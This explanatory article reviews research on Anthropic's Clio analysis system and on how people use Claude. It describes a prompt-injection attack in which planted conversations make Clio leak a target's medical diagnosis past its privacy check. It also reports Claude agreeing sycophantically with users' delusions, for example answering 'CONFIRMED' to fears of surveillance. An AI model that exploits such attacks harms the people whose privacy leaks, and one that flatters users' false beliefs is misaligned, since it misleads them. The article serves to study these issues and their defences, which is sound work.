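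| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct diseases, guessing allowed | Patients for whom the stricter attack gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline guess) | 22% | n/a |
| Claude | 39% | 17% |
| LLaMA 3 | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 | 81% | 65% |

The first column of results overstates how much Clio revealed, because the attacker guessed whenever the output didn't help. In the stricter attack, the attacker answered only if a matching cluster named a disease. With Claude, this happened for 17 of 100 patients, and every answer was right. The much higher numbers for Qwen are weak evidence about Anthropic, because it designed Clio's instructions for Claude.

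The attack was much harder with more conversations. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the stricter version worked with Claude on 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues regard even 2% as a serious breach, since privacy is supposed to hold for everyone and not just for most people. They are right about what "privacy-preserving" ought to mean, but 2% is far too high an estimate of the danger to a typical user. It applies only if someone has singled the user out, knows their symptoms, and has planted conversations in the right sample.

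The most damaging result is that the final privacy check rejected none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. More than half received the top score. This is compatible with the 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues had measured, because the check tests whether a stranger could identify somebody from the text. A description of a middle-aged man with a history of lung cancer passes because it fits many people, but this attacker already knows who the man is and lacks only the diagnosis.

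Clio's instructions don't list ages or diseases among the details to remove, so one could object that Clio never promised to hide them. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the paper's promise was broader than the list. They also tried the attack on 100 conversations that each contained a secret software access key, and recovered the key from 56 of them. That test favoured the attacker, because each conversation asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly.

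### Defences and Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues recommend that designers of such systems plan for planted instructions from the start, and they consider differential privacy the most promising defence. This is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system publishes. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, a system M satisfies the definition when, for every set of possible outputs S,

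Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With small ε and δ, the output looks almost the same whether or not Harrow ever wrote to Claude, so nobody can learn much about her from it. Designers do this by adding random noise. Kairouz had helped develop Urania, a system like Clio with this kind of guarantee, and the researchers tested it. With Claude models and ε set to 25, the stricter attack's answers were correct 48% of the time, down from 100%, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description.

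That is a real improvement, but the formal guarantee contributed little to it. At ε = 25 the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that values this large would probably be inadequate in practice. A stronger guarantee would need more noise, and Urania already misses topics that Clio finds. The guarantee also covers single conversations, so someone who discussed the same illness in many of them would get less protection.

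Anthropic addressed this type of attack in its August 2026 appendix, without naming the paper. It called the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would then have to be selected at random, form a cluster, and get past automated and human review.

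The sampling argument is the strongest of these. If a study samples one conversation in every hundred, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker must plant about 4,900 conversations to expect 49 in the sample. The automated review argument is weak, given how poorly the privacy check performed. Human reviewers might do better, although Annamalai and colleagues also built a version of the attack whose cluster titles look like innocent requests for help with a medical paper.

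Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters the company was about to release. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. The audit is encouraging evidence about that release, but it didn't test CLIOPATRA, because the auditors started with finished clusters and couldn't plant anything. Anthropic's threat model for outside research also doesn't cover its own internal use of Clio, so it leaves out a possibility raised by Annamalai and colleagues, that an outsider might plant the conversations and a curious employee might read the result.

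In response to the software finding, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should also hinder planted conversations. According to Willison's transcript of the team's 2024 video interview, the goal was already for every cluster to represent at least 1,000 people. The smallest cluster that Annamalai and colleagues found in the paper's illustrations had 51 conversations, though the illustrations used public data. With a minimum of 1,000 users, an attacker would need hundreds of accounts, and the model that names the cluster would probably not receive the target's summary. If the model still received only 50 summaries per cluster, as the researchers assumed, the target's would be included about one time in twenty.

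## What the studies of Claude use found

Three later studies used Clio to study harder questions than what people talk about. McCain and his colleagues asked how people's mood changes when they bring Claude a personal problem, whether Claude's answers could distort their judgement, and how closely they supervise Claude when it works for them. All three studies are observational. The researchers recorded what happened and did not assign anyone to use Claude differently, so the results cannot by themselves show what Claude caused.

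### Emotional support

McCain is the first of 15 authors on Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, published in late June 2025. The paper covers affective use, meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological need, such as seeking advice, coaching, counselling or companionship.

The researchers started with a random sample of 4,459,238 Claude conversations on the free and Pro plans between 6 and 18 April 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed requests to write something, such as a blog post or a story, because these don't necessarily reflect the person's own feelings. It kept the conversations that fitted an affective category, but kept role-play only if the person had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

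The 2.9% is a share of conversations, so the share of people who sometimes confide in Claude could be larger. The figure also depends on what counts as an affective conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a separate check in which Claude picked out conversations that seemed emotionally important to the user. Of these, 14% fell outside every affective category, often because they were requests for medical information, which the researchers had deliberately excluded. Someone who is frightened by a scan result and asks Claude what it means would probably not be counted in the 2.9%.

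Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. The researchers counted any resistance to something the person said or asked for as pushback. Usually Claude was protecting the person, for example by refusing to give dangerous weight-loss advice. The low rate could mean that people seldom said anything Claude ought to challenge, or that Claude was too agreeable. The data can't show which, because nobody counted the times Claude should have objected. The rate is also imprecise, because when human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, they disagreed with Claude's pushback labels in roughly 10% of cases, which is as large as the rate itself.

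To study mood, the researchers used only conversations in which the person had sent at least six messages. Haiku rated the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 to +1. The change in sentiment is

Δ = s(last three messages) − s(first three messages).

For example, if a man begins by writing that he is sick of fighting with his sister (negative, −0.5) and ends by saying he will ring her on Sunday (neutral, 0), his conversation scores +0.5. On average, sentiment rose slightly in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

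The man may feel no better, though. People who want help usually start with the problem and end by discussing what to do about it, so their language would become more neutral even if the advice were useless. McCain and his colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. Many people also end by saying thank you. The study had no comparison group, so he might have cheered up just as much after talking to a friend. The researchers also looked only at single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone who left every chat slightly happier was depending on Claude more each month.

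The researchers told Haiku to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the feeling it expressed, giving "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. That is consistent for a measure of tone, but it means a positive score is not evidence of recovery. They tested the scoring on film reviews and tweets, not on messages from people asking for help. It matched the existing labels for 92% of the reviews and 68% of the tweets, which were harder to score because they had three possible labels instead of two.

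In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, McCain said that the team could not claim lasting benefits but that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring". The physician and researcher Eric Topol told Axios that very short-term relief from anxiety or depression was not the goal, and called for "large, rigorous trials that are of longer duration". In such a trial, researchers would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and compare them with the others months later.

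Anthropic has since run a longer study. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, questioned 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage. Anthropic found that users' wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Because the study wasn't a trial, it doesn't show that deliberate use makes people happier. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate.

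### Disempowerment

McCain and his colleagues left delusions and extreme use out of the 2025 study. Some of these cases turned up in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues that appeared in January 2026. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, designed and carried out all the experimental analysis, and wrote most of the paper. McCain, the second of four authors, helped with the technical implementation and gave feedback on the paper.

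Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a woman tells Claude about a quarrel with her brother over their mother's house. Having heard only her side, Claude might agree that he has been plotting to get the house. It might say that he is a bad person and she owes him nothing. Or it might write a message cutting him off, which she sends unchanged.

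None of this proves that Claude has disempowered her. Her brother may really be plotting, and she may have wanted to cut him off for years. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or gives the person fabricated information. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

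| What Claude might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The highest rate of severe cases was about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% about software development. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

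The rates for the severe level are less precise than they look. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating that is off by one level can confuse moderate with severe.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what the person already believed than by inventing things, which it rarely did. In some conversations, users described being followed or spied on, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built further suspicions on its answer. These examples are good evidence that such exchanges happen, but not of how often, because Clio's cluster descriptions lean towards harm.

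The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average where users had acted against their values, often because they said they regretted it.

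This doesn't show that people like being misled, because most users never rate a conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated an answer that challenged them. But the pattern matters because AI companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. To test one such model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected those that the model scored highest. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so on these prompts, at least, standard preference training would not have fixed the problem.

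McCain's result about sentiment can still be right, because one severe case in 1,300 conversations is too rare to move an average. The two studies also measured different things. If Claude tells a frightened man that his neighbours really are watching him and that he isn't going mad, he may end the conversation relieved and grateful, which raises his sentiment score. He may give Claude a thumbs up, although he now has a stronger reason to fear his neighbours. The absence of negative spirals is reassuring about distress during a conversation, but it isn't evidence that people leave with accurate beliefs.

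A better mood during a chat may not last, either. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 on the psychological effects of sustained interaction with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. These trials are much stronger evidence on the question Topol raised than a change of tone over a few messages.

### Supervising agents

People can delegate more to an agent than to a chatbot, because an agent edits files and runs commands itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, lists McCain first among its 20 authors. This suggests he led the work, although Anthropic didn't specify who did what.

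Most of the evidence came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a user gives it an instruction, it works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The researchers called this a turn and measured how long turns lasted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

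The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. McCain and his colleagues inferred that the models could already work more independently than people allowed. That is plausible, but working time is an imperfect measure of independence because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The figures also predate some much longer projects. Later in 2026, Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

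At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. The researchers compared how often newer and more experienced users turned it on and how often they interrupted Claude.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
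| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users trusted Claude more but also interrupted it more. The researchers suggested that beginners check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is probably part of the explanation, but people who found Claude unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have attempted harder tasks. Not every interruption was supervision, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

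Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Whether it asked at the right moments is unknown.

To look beyond programming, the researchers sampled 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an apparently risky action was real or part of a security test.

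They advised against rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that these would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The advice suits Anthropic, which sells agents, and the data support only part of it. Experienced users move away from step-by-step approval, but the study didn't measure how often they caught serious mistakes afterwards.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported on what users delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. McCain appears only in the report's acknowledgements. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. It did more per instruction for users who knew the subject well, taking 12 actions for experts and five for novices.

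Since then, automatic approval has become a poor measure of trust, because it is now the default in Claude Code and users have to opt in to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company announced the new default in August and said in October that it would extend it to most Claude apps.

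Supervision is also becoming harder as agents produce more, because people have to notice a problem before they can step in. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

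### Effects outside the conversation

McCain told Field that researchers who have only conversations are "left to sort of guess" at the real effect on society, which makes some of the most important problems hard to study. A transcript may show the message the woman sent her brother, but not whether they ever spoke again. The brother may never have used Claude, so he isn't in the data. McCain wants future research to include people like the brother.

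Anthropic has begun to ask people directly about their hopes and fears. In December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. It reached far more people than a team of human interviewers could, but all of them were Claude users. Anthropic has also surveyed Americans in general, which is closer to what McCain had in mind. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

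### Independence and outside researchers

That distrust is a problem for a team that needs Anthropic's approval to publish studies of Claude. Field pointed out that companies tend to like transparency until it hurts business. She added that Anthropic was already under pressure from the Trump administration, which an unwelcome report could make worse.

Ganguli replied that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders. He also argued that honesty is in Anthropic's interest because it earns the trust of the public and policymakers. Other members of the team told Field that they had seen no tangible reason to worry so far. The disempowerment paper supports their view, since a chatbot company can't be comfortable reporting that users give higher ratings to conversations that may mislead them. But outsiders see only the work that Anthropic has approved, so they can't tell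 whether the company has held anything back.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave three outside groups access to Clio's results: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group chose its own questions and received summary data on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers could publish findings that made Anthropic look bad, and the company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential company information, details that might help people break its rules, and accuracy.

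The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In early results from Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. People may partly be matching Claude's tone, which is another reason for caution about the 2025 sentiment result. METR's preliminary analysis suggested that newer models save programmers more time.

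Under the pilot, Anthropic no longer chooses every question and can't suppress a result merely because it is unflattering. Anthropic also released the summary data, so others can check the researchers' conclusions. But it still chose groups that it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers, according to its appendix on the pilot. McCain's team had the final say over what data to share. The team altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. It also withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

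That may well have been the right decision, but the Oxford researchers couldn't check it because they never saw the conversations. They and the other groups had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's own users, who use it for different kinds of work. The data also excluded business customers. Because each study used a single random sample, none of the groups could follow a user over time or find out what happened after a conversation ended.
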